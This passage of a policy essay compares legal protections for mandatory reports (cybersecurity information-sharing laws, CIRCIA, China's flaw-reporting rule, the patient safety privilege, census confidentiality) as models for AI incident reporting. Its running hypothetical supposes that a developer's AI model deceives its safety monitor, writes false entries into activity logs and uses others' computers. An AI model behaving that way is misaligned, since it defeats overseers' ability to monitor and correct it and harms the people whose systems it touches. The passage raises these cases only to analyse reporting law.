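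This gap has probably mattered little in practice, because indicators mostly describe attackers. A list of missed log reviews probably wouldn't count as an indicator, so Tamarack could share the technique its model used and leave out the missed reviews. An AI incident report is much more likely than an indicator to contain evidence of its author's own wrongdoing.

The ban on regulation has an exception under which indicators may "inform the development or implementation" of cybersecurity rules, according to the text on govinfo. If companies in one industry keep reporting attacks through the same software, their regulator can require all of them to patch it. The regulator can later fine a company that doesn't, provided it proves the violation with evidence other than those reports. "Implementation" is vaguer than "development", and an official might argue that it includes deciding whom to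 inspect.

When thousands of companies submit reports, a government can usually use them to write general rules without punishing any one company for what it reported. This works less well with only five AI developers. If Tamarack were the only one using an unreleased model to write training code, a new rule on that practice would affect only Tamarack.

### Seven recipients and no firewall

The Act requires CISA's system to pass indicators automatically to Homeland Security, Justice, Defense, Commerce, Energy, the Treasury and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Any delay requires the agreement of all seven agencies' heads. Automatic sharing helps agencies respond to fast-moving attacks, but it also gives the indicators to prosecutors and intelligence officers.

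The President may designate a second agency to receive indicators, but Congress excluded the Defense Department, including the National Security Agency (NSA). By contrast, the White House chose a Pentagon official to design the federal channel for AI incidents.

CISA also removes the sender's identity from an indicator and needs the company's consent to reveal it to other agencies, according to *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), a report by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general. An official at the Justice Department may therefore see an attack method without knowing which company shared it.

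### What the inspectors found

The Act requires the seven agencies' inspectors general to report every two years on how officials used the information. Their latest review, the *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General, 2025), covers 2023 and 2024. It found that agencies had used and shared indicators appropriately. No agency reported sharing unrelated personal information, receiving a notice about a failure to remove it, or harming anyone's privacy.

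Much of this is based on what officials told the inspectors. At Homeland Security, the inspectors sampled 34 unclassified indicators, out of more than 11 million shared in the two years, to check classification and timeliness. They relied mostly on CISA's answers to assess privacy.

The removal rule probably contributed to the clean record, because CISA's software flags possible personal information and sends it to a human reviewer. But malicious web addresses seldom contain anyone's private details. A clean record with such material is weak evidence of how officials would treat Tamarack's account of its own failings, which many more of them would want to use.

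The inspectors also had to report how often prosecutors used shared information to bring the listed charges. The Justice Department said it didn't track this, because evidence in a case may come from several sources. Senior prosecutors generally couldn't recall any case where they had used the information as evidence. That doesn't cover leads, so it isn't known whether an indicator ever started an investigation. Under H.R. 9477, showing that a case was independent of a developer's report would require this kind of record.

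Use of CISA's exchange system has meanwhile fallen a long way from its peak. The figures come from DHS OIG.

| Year | Participants | Indicators shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

Participation nearly tripled between 2016 and 2020 and then fell by two-thirds under the same clauses, so the clauses alone can't explain this pattern. DHS OIG blames the fall in participation on weak outreach by CISA. It attributes the collapse in indicators to the departure of a single federal partner that had supplied about 9 million of them. FedScoop's *CISA’s outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says* reported that this partner had stopped sharing because of unspecified security concerns.

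The 2024 recovery is just as fragile, because one private cybersecurity platform that joined that March supplied 89 percent of the indicators in the public collection and 83 percent of those in the federal one. Without it, the total would have been about 1.5 million indicators, and even that figure probably counts many of them twice because the two collections overlap. Companies also share threat information by email, in meetings and through industry groups, so a decline in sharing through this system doesn't prove that they share less overall.

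Participation might have been even lower without the legal protections. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2025), a review by Congress's auditors, concluded that policies and actions under the Act had helped sharing. But the Act also produced the free exchange system, so this finding doesn't separate the effect of the use limits from the effect of that system.

A ban on regulatory use may not be enough to make AI developers candid. Nearly ten years after the cybersecurity ban became law, the Justice Department's inspectors reported that some companies still believed that cooperating with law enforcement could bring "negative business and regulatory consequences". The inspectors don't say how many companies believed this, or whether those companies knew about the ban. Some may also have doubted, correctly, that the ban covered everything they would tell an FBI agent.

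### The law lapses

Congress wrote the 2015 Act to last ten years. It expired on September 30, 2025, just before a government shutdown, and has depended on short extensions since.

| Dates | Status of the Act |
|---|---|
| December 18, 2015 to September 30, 2025 | In force |
| October 1 to November 12, 2025 | Lapsed |
| November 12, 2025 to January 30, 2026 | In force under the bill that ended the shutdown |
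| January 31 to February 3, 2026 | Lapsed |
| February 3 to September 30, 2026 | In force under an annual spending law |
| October 1 to December 11, 2026 | In force under a stopgap spending law |

Congress last extended the cyber information-sharing law in September, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*. On November 23, Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) noted that the law was 18 days from expiring a third time.

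Companies kept their protection for information they had shared before a lapse. The expiry clause, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Title 6, §1510* (2026), keeps the Act's provisions in effect for information obtained while the Act was in force. An agency that received an indicator in August 2025 therefore couldn't use it for a forbidden purpose in October. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) told clients the same thing, but warned that information shared after September 30 would lack the Act's protections.

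If a company shared an attack method with CISA on October 15, 2025, the Act's exemption from public-records requests, its antitrust protection and its ban on regulatory use didn't apply that day. The February 2026 renewal applied them retroactively from the original expiry date, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026). But the company's lawyer had to decide in October whether to share the method, without knowing whether Congress would do this. A retroactive law also can't undo the release of a document that an agency has already made public.

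The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) warned that without the Act, companies might share less and the market for cybersecurity services might collapse. No such collapse seems to have happened. Michael Daniel, who leads an organization of companies that share threat intelligence, said he hadn't seen "too much change", according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organizations from starting. CyberScoop reported that CISA said it could lawfully run its exchange system even if the Act expired.

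This evidence is thin because it relies heavily on one well-placed observer and the longer lapse lasted only six weeks. Companies that already had contracts, software and working relationships had little reason to abandon them over what looked like a temporary gap. An AI developer writing its first incident report would have no such arrangements to keep it reporting during a lapse.

Almost nobody in Congress objects to the protections themselves. A House committee voted unanimously to extend them to 2035, and a long renewal has support from both parties in the Senate. But Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible, wants the renewal to also ban the government from pressuring social media companies over speech. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, accused him of confusing the Act with the agency CISA, which has the same initials and angered Paul through its dealings with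 those companies. In November, business groups asked Congress to put a ten-year renewal into the annual defense bill instead, according to *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026).

An expiry date therefore lets one well-placed legislator block the renewal of a popular protection over an unrelated dispute. It also serves a reasonable purpose, making Congress revisit a law as technology changes. The 2015 Act doesn't mention AI. Daniel thinks its definitions could cover much of what companies need to share about AI, but he would like to add threats such as *distillation attacks*, in which someone trains a model on another model's answers to copy its abilities. He favors a medium-term renewal to give Congress time to do this. Congress could also get that review by requiring a report every five years, and the protections wouldn't lapse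 if it missed the date.

Expiry would be more dangerous in a law that makes reporting mandatory. When the 2015 Act lapsed, a worried company could stop sharing. If an AI law's enforcement bar expired but its duty to report didn't, Tamarack would have to keep describing its failures to officials who could now punish it for them. A legislature that wants an expiry date should make the duty and the protection expire together. It should also copy the 2015 Act's clause that keeps protecting earlier submissions, because otherwise Tamarack would have to write every report as if the protection had already expired.

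### CIRCIA: mandatory reports with limits on their use

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) is closer to the AI laws because it makes reporting compulsory. Companies in critical industries will have to tell CISA about a serious cyber incident within 72 hours and about a ransom payment within 24 hours. Its limits on how governments may use these reports do not expire.

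CISA's proposed rule would cover most companies above small-business size in 16 sectors, including information technology, so it would probably cover Tamarack. *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) lists the effects that would make an incident reportable, including a substantial loss of confidentiality. Theft of a model's weights would seem to qualify even if nobody was hurt, which is not the case under SB 53.

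Section 681e permits largely the same uses as the 2015 Act and adds investigating and prosecuting crimes that arise from the reported incident. CIRCIA also keeps reports, and documents that a company creates solely to prepare them, out of evidence and discovery. H.R. 9477 borrows this approach.

CIRCIA forbids federal, state, local and tribal governments from using information about an incident to regulate a company if they obtained it "solely" through a report to CISA. This enforcement bar applies whether or not the company's activities were lawful. Like the 2015 Act, CIRCIA allows reports to inform new cybersecurity rules.

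The word "solely" takes away much of the protection, because many of these companies must report the same incident elsewhere. A hospital that loses patient records has to notify the health department, which can then fine it without using the CISA report. To reduce this duplication, CIRCIA exempts a company from reporting to CISA if it sends another federal agency substantially similar information on a similar schedule and the two agencies have an agreement to share it. But the proposed rule listed no existing requirement that would qualify, and CISA didn't commit to relaxing these conditions at its June 2026 town halls.

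The bar has another exception for regulators that accept a CISA filing in place of a report they require. These regulators may use the CISA report for enforcement. The exception makes sense for regulators, which would otherwise give up evidence by accepting a shared form, but it means companies get less protection in exchange for less paperwork. An AI law that let developers file one report for federal, California and New York regulators would involve the same tradeoff.

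### Losing protection by subpoena

CIRCIA sets no fixed fine for failing to report. A company that fails to report mainly risks losing the protection of the enforcement bar, and section 681d sets out the steps by which this happens.

| What the company does | What the government may do with the information |
|---|---|
| Reports on time | Use it for the listed purposes, but not to regulate the company |
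| Misses the deadline, then answers CISA's request for information | The same |
| Gives no adequate answer within 72 hours of the request, then obeys a subpoena | Pass it to prosecutors or a regulator, who may use it against the company |
| Defies the subpoena | Ask a court to enforce it and punish the company for contempt |

CISA may send the initial request if news reports or other information the government has give it reason to believe that a company has failed to report. The law treats the company's answer as if it had been filed through the normal reporting process. If CISA has to issue a subpoena, its director may give the facts to prosecutors or regulators after deciding that they could justify a prosecution or a regulatory penalty.

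This gives a company a strong reason to answer when CISA asks and a much weaker one to report before then. Suppose thieves copy Tamarack's weights through an account the company had promised to close, and a regulator could fine it $1 million for the lapse. If Tamarack reports on time, the regulator can't base the fine on the report. If it waits and CISA never learns of the theft, there is no report to base a fine on. If CISA does ask, Tamarack can answer within 72 hours and be in nearly the same position as if it had reported on time. Tamarack risks the fine only if it refuses to answer or answers inadequately.

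A company may have other reasons to report promptly. It might want CISA's help, want to obey the law, or worry about its federal contracts, since the proposed rule would let officials consider suspending companies that don't comply. But the subpoena exception gives companies more reason to make late answers complete than to file first reports quickly.

If Congress had removed the protection as soon as a company missed the deadline, waiting would have been riskier, but a company that was one day late would have had a strong reason never to report. A compromise for AI incidents would be to give late reports partial protection, for example by allowing a regulator to impose half the usual penalty. H.R. 9477 instead addresses the problem by fining a developer for each day it fails to report, while protecting what it eventually reports.

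CIRCIA's limits on use haven't had a real test, because the duty to report depends on a final rule. CISA published its proposal in April 2024, and the statute gave it 18 months to finish. It still hadn't issued the final rule on September 4, 2026, four and a half years after Congress passed CIRCIA. Fein and colleagues wrote that day that the administration's September target looked unlikely. A White House review could take up to 90 days, and CISA had not ruled out asking for more comments.

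### China's 48-hour rule

Some participants in the CIRCIA town halls feared that CISA would collect a dangerous amount of detail about companies' defenses and unrepaired weaknesses. Legal limits on how the government uses this information don't protect it from hackers. In January 2024, hackers broke into a CISA system that held security assessments of chemical plants, although the agency found no evidence that they had taken any data. A government may also want to exploit the information it collects, and a Chinese rule has made this a serious concern.

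Since September 2021, companies that supply software and network equipment in China have had to report security flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of them. The report describes the product, the affected versions, and the flaw's technical features and likely harm. Two days is often too short to write and distribute a fix, so the ministry may learn how to break into a product while its users are still exposed. The rule also restricts publishing flaws before a fix is available, and generally forbids sharing unpublished flaws with foreign organizations other than the product's supplier.

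The rule requires the ministry's database to pass the reports simultaneously to CNCERT, the national cyber emergency team, and to a notification center linked to the police. Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso found in a 2023 Atlantic Council report that CNCERT's partners with access to vulnerability information included a Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security. Western governments accuse this civilian intelligence service of running hacking campaigns.

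In 2022, Microsoft said it had seen Chinese state hackers use more *zero-days*, flaws that have no fix yet, and that the increase probably reflected the rule's first full year. That inference is reasonable but unproven, because hackers can also find flaws themselves or buy them, and Microsoft saw only the attacks it detected. Cary and Del Rosso showed a route by which reports could reach the Ministry of State Security, but not that its officers used any particular report. Nobody has publicly traced a single flaw from a company's mandatory report to a Chinese attack. The ministry also had access to vulnerabilities before 2021, because one of its bureaus already ran a national database of them.

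The Chinese government expects companies to take these duties seriously. In late 2021, an engineer at Alibaba's cloud division found a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used free program, and the company told the volunteers who maintained it, as is standard in security research. The industry ministry then suspended a cybersecurity partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company hadn't promptly told the ministry too.

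American law is better on paper, since the 2015 Act doesn't include attacking a foreign network among its permitted uses. But the Act also says that it doesn't affect "authorized law enforcement or intelligence activities". An agency might read that clause as letting it use a shared flaw in an operation that it could lawfully conduct anyway. The closed list of uses supports the opposite reading, but a court would rarely get to decide between the two because such operations are secret. The United States also keeps some of the flaws its own agencies discover to use in espionage, under a review process it published in 2017.

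AI reports could create the same temptation. If Tamarack explained exactly how its model had deceived the monitor, an intelligence service could use the method against other systems with the same weakness. It would then have a reason to delay warning the owners of those systems. Neither SB 53 nor H.R. 9477 would clearly prevent this use.

Legislators could reduce the risk by changing when officials get the details. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires urgent reports of product flaws only when attackers are already exploiting them. An AI law could require Tamarack to report within 72 hours that a model had deceived its monitor and whether anyone was in danger, but let the company withhold the technique until it had repaired the monitor. Officials would need an exception when other developers were exposed to the same technique, since those developers couldn't defend themselves without knowing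 it.

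## Patient safety: a legal privilege narrowed by courts and overlapping duties

Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, a hospital can send its analyses of medical errors to a private *patient safety organization*, and patients' lawyers, regulators and disciplinary boards normally can't get them. Most hospital analyses of errors never reach a government agency, whereas American cybersecurity agencies receive companies' reports but must obey limits on using them.

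The patient safety privilege gives stronger protection than any of the AI laws, but it doesn't cover records that a hospital has to keep for another reason. Hospitals have many other record-keeping duties, and courts are still deciding which documents the privilege covers. An AI developer that has to report one incident to several governments could face the same problem.

### How the 2005 Act works

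In 1999 the Institute of Medicine estimated that preventable errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 people a year in American hospitals. It blamed most errors on faulty systems, not reckless individuals. Hospitals could learn from each other's mistakes by sharing reports of them, but they feared that plaintiffs would use the reports as evidence in malpractice suits.

Joining the program is voluntary, as the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) explained in its final rule, *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement* (Federal Register, 2008). The Act (U.S. Code, *Title 42 § 299b–22* and the section before it) sets conditions for the organizations that HHS lists. Each must make safer care its main activity, contract with more than one provider, and not be a health insurer. These organizations study the reports that hospitals send them and advise those hospitals.

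The Act makes this material *privileged*, so nobody can normally subpoena it, demand it in discovery or put it in evidence. The Act also makes it *confidential*, so people may not disclose it even when there is no lawsuit. Anyone who knowingly or recklessly discloses material that identifies a provider faces a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for each act.

The privilege also applies when agencies write rules. Unlike the cybersecurity laws, the Act bars an agency from introducing a hospital's protected analysis as evidence in a rulemaking proceeding.

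There are several exceptions:

- A judge may allow the material into a criminal case after reading it privately and finding that it contains evidence of a crime, matters to the case and isn't reasonably available elsewhere.
- Anyone may disclose it if every provider it identifies agrees.
- A hospital may give it to the body that accredits the hospital, or to the Food and Drug Administration if it concerns a product that agency regulates.
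- Someone who reasonably believes that the police need it to enforce criminal law may give it to them.

The privilege usually survives these disclosures. A detective who receives an analysis may read it, but a prosecutor still needs the judge's finding before using it in court. The Act doesn't stop the detective from using the analysis as a lead, so here it gives about as much protection as the EU court gave the Spanish banks.

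### One fall, two documents

The Act doesn't protect medical records, billing information or "any other original patient or provider record". Nor does it protect information that a hospital collects or keeps separately from its patient safety system, and sending a copy to a safety organization doesn't change that. The Act also leaves state reporting duties in place, which creates a difficulty when a hospital must record an event for the state and also wants to analyze it in confidence.

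The Kentucky Supreme Court considered a simple example in *Baptist Healthcare System, Inc. v. Kitchen* (Bisig, 2025). In May 2022, Marietta Jones, a patient with symptoms of liver disease, fell and fractured her hip on her way to the bathroom with one caregiver beside her. Her illness had affected her mental state, and she couldn't remember the fall. When she sued, the hospital withheld an eight-page incident report and a forty-page analysis of the causes.

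| Question | Incident report | Analysis of causes |
|---|---|---|
| Is it a kind of document the Act can cover? | Yes | Yes |
| Did the hospital prepare it for a safety organization and send it there? | The hospital's safety director swore that it did | Yes, on the same director's evidence |
| Could it improve care? | The court didn't need to decide | Yes |
| Did the hospital also make it to meet another legal duty? | Yes, a state duty to track incidents | The court identified none |
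| Could Jones have it? | Yes | No |

The state regulation behind the incident report required hospitals to have effective procedures for tracking incidents, but it didn't mention falls. The hospital's own policy on falls required nurses to complete a report before the end of the shift. The court treated a report written under that policy as one that the state required, so the hospital lost the privilege partly because of its own rule.

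The trial judge had also ordered the hospital to hand over the factual parts of the analysis, because Jones's medical record didn't say where or how she fell. The Supreme Court disagreed. Justice Bisig wrote that the Act protects a whole document, with no exception for the facts in it. But the privilege doesn't cover the facts themselves, so Jones could look for them in other records or question the caregiver under oath.

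### How the courts got there

Kentucky's court had first considered the problem in *Tibbs v. Bunnell* (Scott, 2014). Luvetta Goff died after elective spine surgery at the University of Kentucky's hospital, and a surgical nurse filed a report that day. The hospital wrote all its incident reports in a database that sent them to its safety organization every 45 days. Kentucky required hospitals to keep incident reports, but the hospital had no separate version for the state.

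Three justices concluded that a hospital can't make a required record privileged by storing it only in the protected system. They told the trial judge to read the report privately and separate what a state-required report would normally contain from anything the Act protected. Two dissenters agreed that Goff's family should get the required information, but they objected to judges searching the protected system for it because they thought this would discourage hospitals from joining. They would have made the hospital produce the state-required report instead.

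In May 2016, HHS issued guidance that sided with the plurality on the main question. It described two ways hospitals seemed to be abusing the Act. Some kept required records only in the protected system and then refused to disclose them. Others put a copy there, destroyed the original and claimed the copy was privileged. HHS said neither method made the records privileged, and told hospitals to meet their other legal duties outside the protected system.

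Four months later the Kentucky court used the guidance to reach a compromise. In *Baptist Health Richmond, Inc. v. Clouse* (Keller, 2016), a man whose wife had died after surgery sought every report about her. The trial judge had protected only documents that the hospital made for the "sole purpose" of sending them to a safety organization. The state Supreme Court set that order aside. If a hospital proves that it has met its state reporting duties, judges may not review its protected system. If it can't, a judge may search the system for the information that the state reports should have contained.

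Florida went further in *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida, Inc.* (Pariente, 2017). Marie Charles suffered a severe neurological injury, and her family asked the hospital for three years of records about harm to Charles and other patients. The hospital supplied the reports it had filed with the state and two internal reports about Charles, but withheld its other internal reports.

The Florida Supreme Court ordered disclosure because state law required hospitals to create and keep such reports, and because the state constitution gave patients a right to see them. The first reason fits the Act's wording fairly well. The second is much weaker because the Act's privilege applies "notwithstanding" state law. Otherwise, a state could abolish the privilege by granting everyone access.

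Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida (2017) similarly argued in its petition to the U.S. Supreme Court that a state can't override Congress's definition of protected material. The Court declined to hear the case that October, according to Baker Donelson's *Peer Review Not Protected*. Two Florida justices had dissented because the family and the hospital had already settled, WUSF (2017) reported.

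The hospital also had reason to feel misled. According to Justice Pariente's opinion, HHS's 2008 rule let hospitals collect everything in one protected system and take out whatever the state required before reporting it. Southern Baptist had done this with the two reports about Charles. In 2016, HHS told hospitals to meet their state reporting duties outside that system.

### When the privilege held

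The Illinois Walgreens case of 2012 is especially relevant to AI because a regulator wanted the documents. The state's professional licensing department sought Walgreens' reports of medication errors by three pharmacists. Walgreens swore that its only such reports were those it created in a system that sent them to a safety organization, and an appeals court protected the reports from disclosure. Justice Scott distinguished the case in *Tibbs*, pointing out that Illinois didn't require pharmacies to file such reports.

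In *Daley v. Teruel* (2018), another Illinois appeals court protected a hospital's incident reports from a malpractice plaintiff. The hospital had shown that it wrote the reports for its safety organization and sent them there. The court held that the federal Act overrode the trial judge's order to produce them.

A Florida appeals court upheld the privilege despite *Charles* in *Tallahassee Memorial Healthcare, Inc. v. Wiles* (Nordby, 2022). A hospital employee had written a safety report 12 days after a baby was born with breathing trouble, and doctors later diagnosed the baby with cerebral palsy. The judges read the report privately and decided that it didn't describe an "adverse incident" under the state's reporting law, partly because nobody had diagnosed a brain or spinal injury when the employee wrote it. The hospital had also sent the report to its safety organization, whereas the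 disputed reports in *Charles* had never left the hospital.

The court held that the report was privileged and that the Act overrode the constitutional right of access. It asked the Florida Supreme Court to review both points, but the parties settled first, according to the American Association for Justice's *Wiles v. Tallahassee Memorial Healthcare, Inc* (2023).

Federal judges have also disagreed over whether a document can serve two purposes and stay privileged. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that a Florida trial judge had been wrong to require a "sole purpose", a phrase that doesn't appear in the Act's definition. The trial judge then ruled that a hospital could withhold its quality-of-care files from a doctor suing over his dismissal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Doctor Denied Access to Hospital’s Patient Safety Data* (2024). A hospital may therefore be able to use a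 protected analysis for its own management without losing the privilege. Its claim to privilege is much weaker if a state also requires the document.

Hospitals can also lose on simpler grounds. In *Adams v. Bassett Healthcare Network* (Corcoran, 2026), a nursing assistant in a psychiatric unit said that a New York hospital had fired him for reporting unsafe conditions. The hospital refused to give him two reports, one of which he had written. The court ordered it to produce both because it hadn't shown that either had reached a safety organization, even though the form carried a standard confidentiality notice.

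### Participation after the rulings

Parks, writing for the American Medical Association, warned that disclosure in lawsuits can stifle the sharing of incident reports. Hospitals nevertheless seem to have kept joining patient safety organizations. The law firm Wilson Elser's *The New York Appellate Division’s First PSQIA Decision Denies Privilege Protection* (2026) describes providers joining "in ever increasing numbers", but gives no figures.

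HHS's inspector general surveyed hospitals in 2019, two years after *Charles*. More than half of general hospitals were working with a safety organization, and nearly all of those considered it valuable. Most of them believed its feedback had helped prevent repeated errors. Hospitals that hadn't joined often thought the program would duplicate their other safety work.

These opinions are encouraging, but they come from hospitals that chose to join and stay, and they reflect a belief that advice prevented errors rather than a measured drop in injuries. Participation is an imperfect test of the privilege too, because since 2017 federal rules for health plans sold on the insurance exchanges have also encouraged larger hospitals to join a safety organization or adopt an alternative. Membership also doesn't show how candid the reports are, since a hospital worried about *Charles* could stay in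 the program and send blander ones.

### The patients' case

The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, argued in *Wiles* that patients deserve all relevant information about their care. Its members have a financial interest in getting these documents, but many voters agree. More than 80 percent of Florida voters supported the 2004 ballot initiative that created the state's right of access. The initiative was meant partly to let people check a hospital's history before choosing it, so the right covers incidents involving other patients.

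Jones's case shows why an injured person may need the hospital's own account. She couldn't remember the fall, her medical record didn't explain it, and the caregiver who saw it worked for the defendant. She got the incident report only because a Kentucky regulation required hospitals to track incidents. In a state without such a rule, the hospital might have been able to keep both documents secret, so lighter regulation may leave patients with less information.

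Defenders of the privilege can reply that patients lose nothing, because hospitals wouldn't write candid analyses if plaintiffs could read them. This is plausible for frank accounts of management failures, but less convincing for basic incident reports, which hospitals need for their daily work. Hospitals would write some of the analyses even without the privilege, because the main American hospital accreditor requires its members to analyze the causes of the most serious events.

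Senator Edward Kennedy, who supported the Act, said that Congress had drafted the privilege carefully so that it wouldn't "accidentally shield" people who harmed patients through negligence. The Kentucky decisions come fairly close to that aim, because patients can get a factual report while hospitals keep the analysis confidential. Florida law also requires hospitals to have a system for telling patients when they have been the subject of an adverse incident. A duty like that lets legislators protect an analysis without leaving the injured person uninformed.

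The Act forbids a hospital to punish someone for reporting in good faith, but the hospital in *Adams* invoked the Act's privilege against an employee who accused it of similar retaliation. The court left open whether the privilege should apply in whistleblower cases. The Tamarack employee who warned about the monitor in January could face the same tactic if her warning went into a protected system. A privilege for AI companies should let employees use their own reports in whistleblower cases.

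### One AI incident, several duties

Suppose Congress gave AI developers the same privilege, and Tamarack sent its forty-page investigation to a private AI safety organization. The company must also report the incident to California and New York, and perhaps to other governments. If courts followed the Kentucky decisions, they would probably treat its documents like this:

| Tamarack's document | Privileged? |
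|---|---|
| The activity logs, including the false entries | No, because they existed before anyone thought of reporting |
| The one-paragraph incident report | No, because state law requires it |
| The quarterly summary of risk from internal use | No, for the same reason |
| The forty-page investigation, written only for the safety organization | Yes |
| The same investigation, if Tamarack's published framework promised one after every incident | Doubtful |

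The framework in the last row is binding under SB 53 and must cover how the company responds to critical safety incidents. A promise to investigate every incident would resemble the Paducah hospital's policy on falls, which turned a general state rule into a duty to write a particular report. Tamarack's lawyers might therefore advise the company to promise less, and the privilege would then harm safety.

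States could also narrow the privilege through reporting requirements that don't mention it. If New York's office required every developer to explain the cause of an incident, a court following *Clouse* could treat the explanation as state-required material no matter where Tamarack kept it. The scope of the privilege Congress granted would then depend on what each state required.

H.R. 9477's "sole purpose" test for supporting material has a related weakness. An analysis that Tamarack wrote for both the Commerce Department and New York would fail the test. The company could write two versions, but its engineers would spend time on duplicate paperwork while the monitor still needed fixing, and a plaintiff's lawyer could try to use any difference between the versions against the company.

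In *Wiles*, the hospital kept its report secret partly because the event fell below the state's reporting threshold. If Tamarack decided that its model's deception didn't show materially increased risk, it would avoid filing a report and have a stronger claim that its internal documents were privileged. A privilege could thus give companies one more reason to classify borderline incidents as minor. Congress could remove that reason by protecting an analysis only if the developer had also given the government a short factual account of the incident, even if it fell below the threshold.

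That account should be a separate document from the start, because facts and analysis are hard to separate afterward. For example, a sentence explaining that the monitor relied on the model's own labels contains both. A statute could require Tamarack to record within three days what the model did, when, and whose computers it used, and to give that record to the government and to anyone affected. The later report on why it happened could stay privileged even if a state demanded a copy. If the model had used a hospital's computers, the hospital would learn what happened to its systems without suing for the forty pages.

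## Census, tax and contact-tracing records: when governments reopen their own limits

In the hospital cases, the people trying to overcome the privilege were usually injured patients and their families. With census forms, tax returns and contact-tracing data, governments promised to limit their own use of the records and later wanted them for other purposes.

Suppose a state law let officials use Tamarack's incident report only "to protect public safety". That limit could fail in four ways:

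- **Repeal.** The legislature deletes the clause, or suspends it for a while.
- **Reinterpretation.** A new attorney general decides that fines protect public safety, so the same words now allow a fine.
- **A stronger general power.** Another law, perhaps one on subpoenas, lets officials demand the report, and the clause doesn't say which law prevails.
- **Plain breach.** Somebody emails the report to the governor's aide although the clause forbids it.

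Legal limits on how governments use records need different defenses against breach and repeal. The threat of prison, for example, may deter an official from breaching a limit, but an official who acts under a law repealing that limit commits no crime.

### The census rule

Everyone living in the United States must answer the census every ten years. Many businesses must also answer an economic census, which covers figures such as sales and payroll. The Census Bureau's *Title 13* sets out the confidentiality rules for both. Section 9 forbids officials of the Commerce Department, which includes the bureau, from using the information "for any purpose other than the statistical purposes for which it is supplied". They also may not publish anything that identifies a person or business, or let anyone except sworn staff examine individual answers. Under section 214, an official who discloses protected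 answers faces up to five years in prison.

None of the AI laws limits use so strictly, and an incident-reporting law probably couldn't. A statistician never needs to act on what one company wrote, but an office that receives Tamarack's report may need to call the company that afternoon, warn its competitors or order a repair.

### Block totals and names during the Second World War

The census already had a confidentiality rule when the United States entered the Second World War. The historian Margo Anderson and the statistician William Seltzer (2006) trace it to section 11 of the 1929 census law. Their archival work is the main source on what the Census Bureau did next.

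After Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the Census Bureau gave officials block-by-block counts of Japanese Americans. According to Scientific American's *Confirmed*, Anderson and Seltzer found in 2000 that these counts had alerted officials to Japanese American neighborhoods in seven states, including California and Arizona. The government forced more than 110,000 people of Japanese descent from their homes and held most of them in camps.

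The counts contained no names, so they complied with the confidentiality rule. Kenneth Prewitt, a former director of the bureau, told LAist that they "revealed no one's individual identity" but did show which blocks to visit. Suppose soldiers are looking for 1,000 of a city's 100,000 households, and half of those 1,000 are on blocks that contain 2,000 households in total. The soldiers would find 500 of them by knocking on every door on those blocks, compared with about 20 by knocking on 2,000 doors at random.

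Removing names stops officials from singling out an individual, but it doesn't protect a group that the government acts against as a whole. SB 53's anonymized yearly count has the same limit. If it showed that most large developers had reported models deceiving them, the government could act against all large developers without knowing which ones had made those reports.

Congress had to change the law before names could be handed over. In March 1942 it passed the Second War Powers Act. Section 1402 let the Commerce Secretary give individual census records to other agencies for use in the war, despite the confidentiality rule. The Los Angeles Times (2007) reported Anderson and Seltzer's finding that the Census Bureau had helped lobby for the act.

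In August 1943, the Secret Service was investigating reported threats to President Roosevelt and asked the Census Bureau for a list of all Japanese Americans in Washington. The bureau supplied 79 names about a week later. This broke no law, as Fordham University, where Seltzer worked, noted when it announced the research.

The act also applied to answers that people had given in 1940, before anyone proposed it, and they couldn't withdraw them. The power expired in 1947, which restored the protection. Under the 2015 cybersecurity law, by contrast, protection ends when the law expires.

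The list of names went undiscovered for 64 years. The Census Bureau had no record of it and had long denied giving out names. Anderson and Seltzer found the request in the files of the Commerce Department's chief clerk, who handled other agencies' requests for census data. Their discovery proves that the bureau released one list, but it may have released others whose paperwork hasn't survived.

Section 1402 also let the Commerce Secretary release individual records that the bureau had collected from companies, according to a study of business data by Anderson and Seltzer. Anderson writes that Congress didn't remove most of the bureau's remaining authority to release individual-level data until 1976.

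### A company's own copy of the form

After the war, the promise of census confidentiality failed to protect a company in a different way. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, was investigating acquisitions by the St. Regis Paper Company and demanded the company's own copies of its census reports. St. Regis refused because the President and the Census Bureau had both assured companies that these reports were confidential.

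In *St. Regis Paper Co. v. United States* (1961), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the company, holding that section 9 restricted only the Commerce Department's officials and didn't generally prohibit use of the information. The assurances couldn't extend the statute beyond its words. The FTC therefore couldn't take a report from the Census Bureau's files, but it could demand the company's identical copy. Justice Hugo Black, dissenting, accused the government of "picayunish haggling" over the scope of its promise.

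The FTC had used a general power to demand documents, and it won because the confidentiality clause didn't mention the company's own copies of its census reports. In the summer of 1962, the House Committee on Post Office and Civil Service held hearings on bills to protect those copies (*Confidentiality of Census Reports*, 1962). That October, Congress amended section 9 so that other agencies may no longer demand a company's retained copies, and nobody may use them as evidence without the company's consent. The amendment doesn't protect the ledgers from which a company takes its figures, so an investigator can still prove the same facts.

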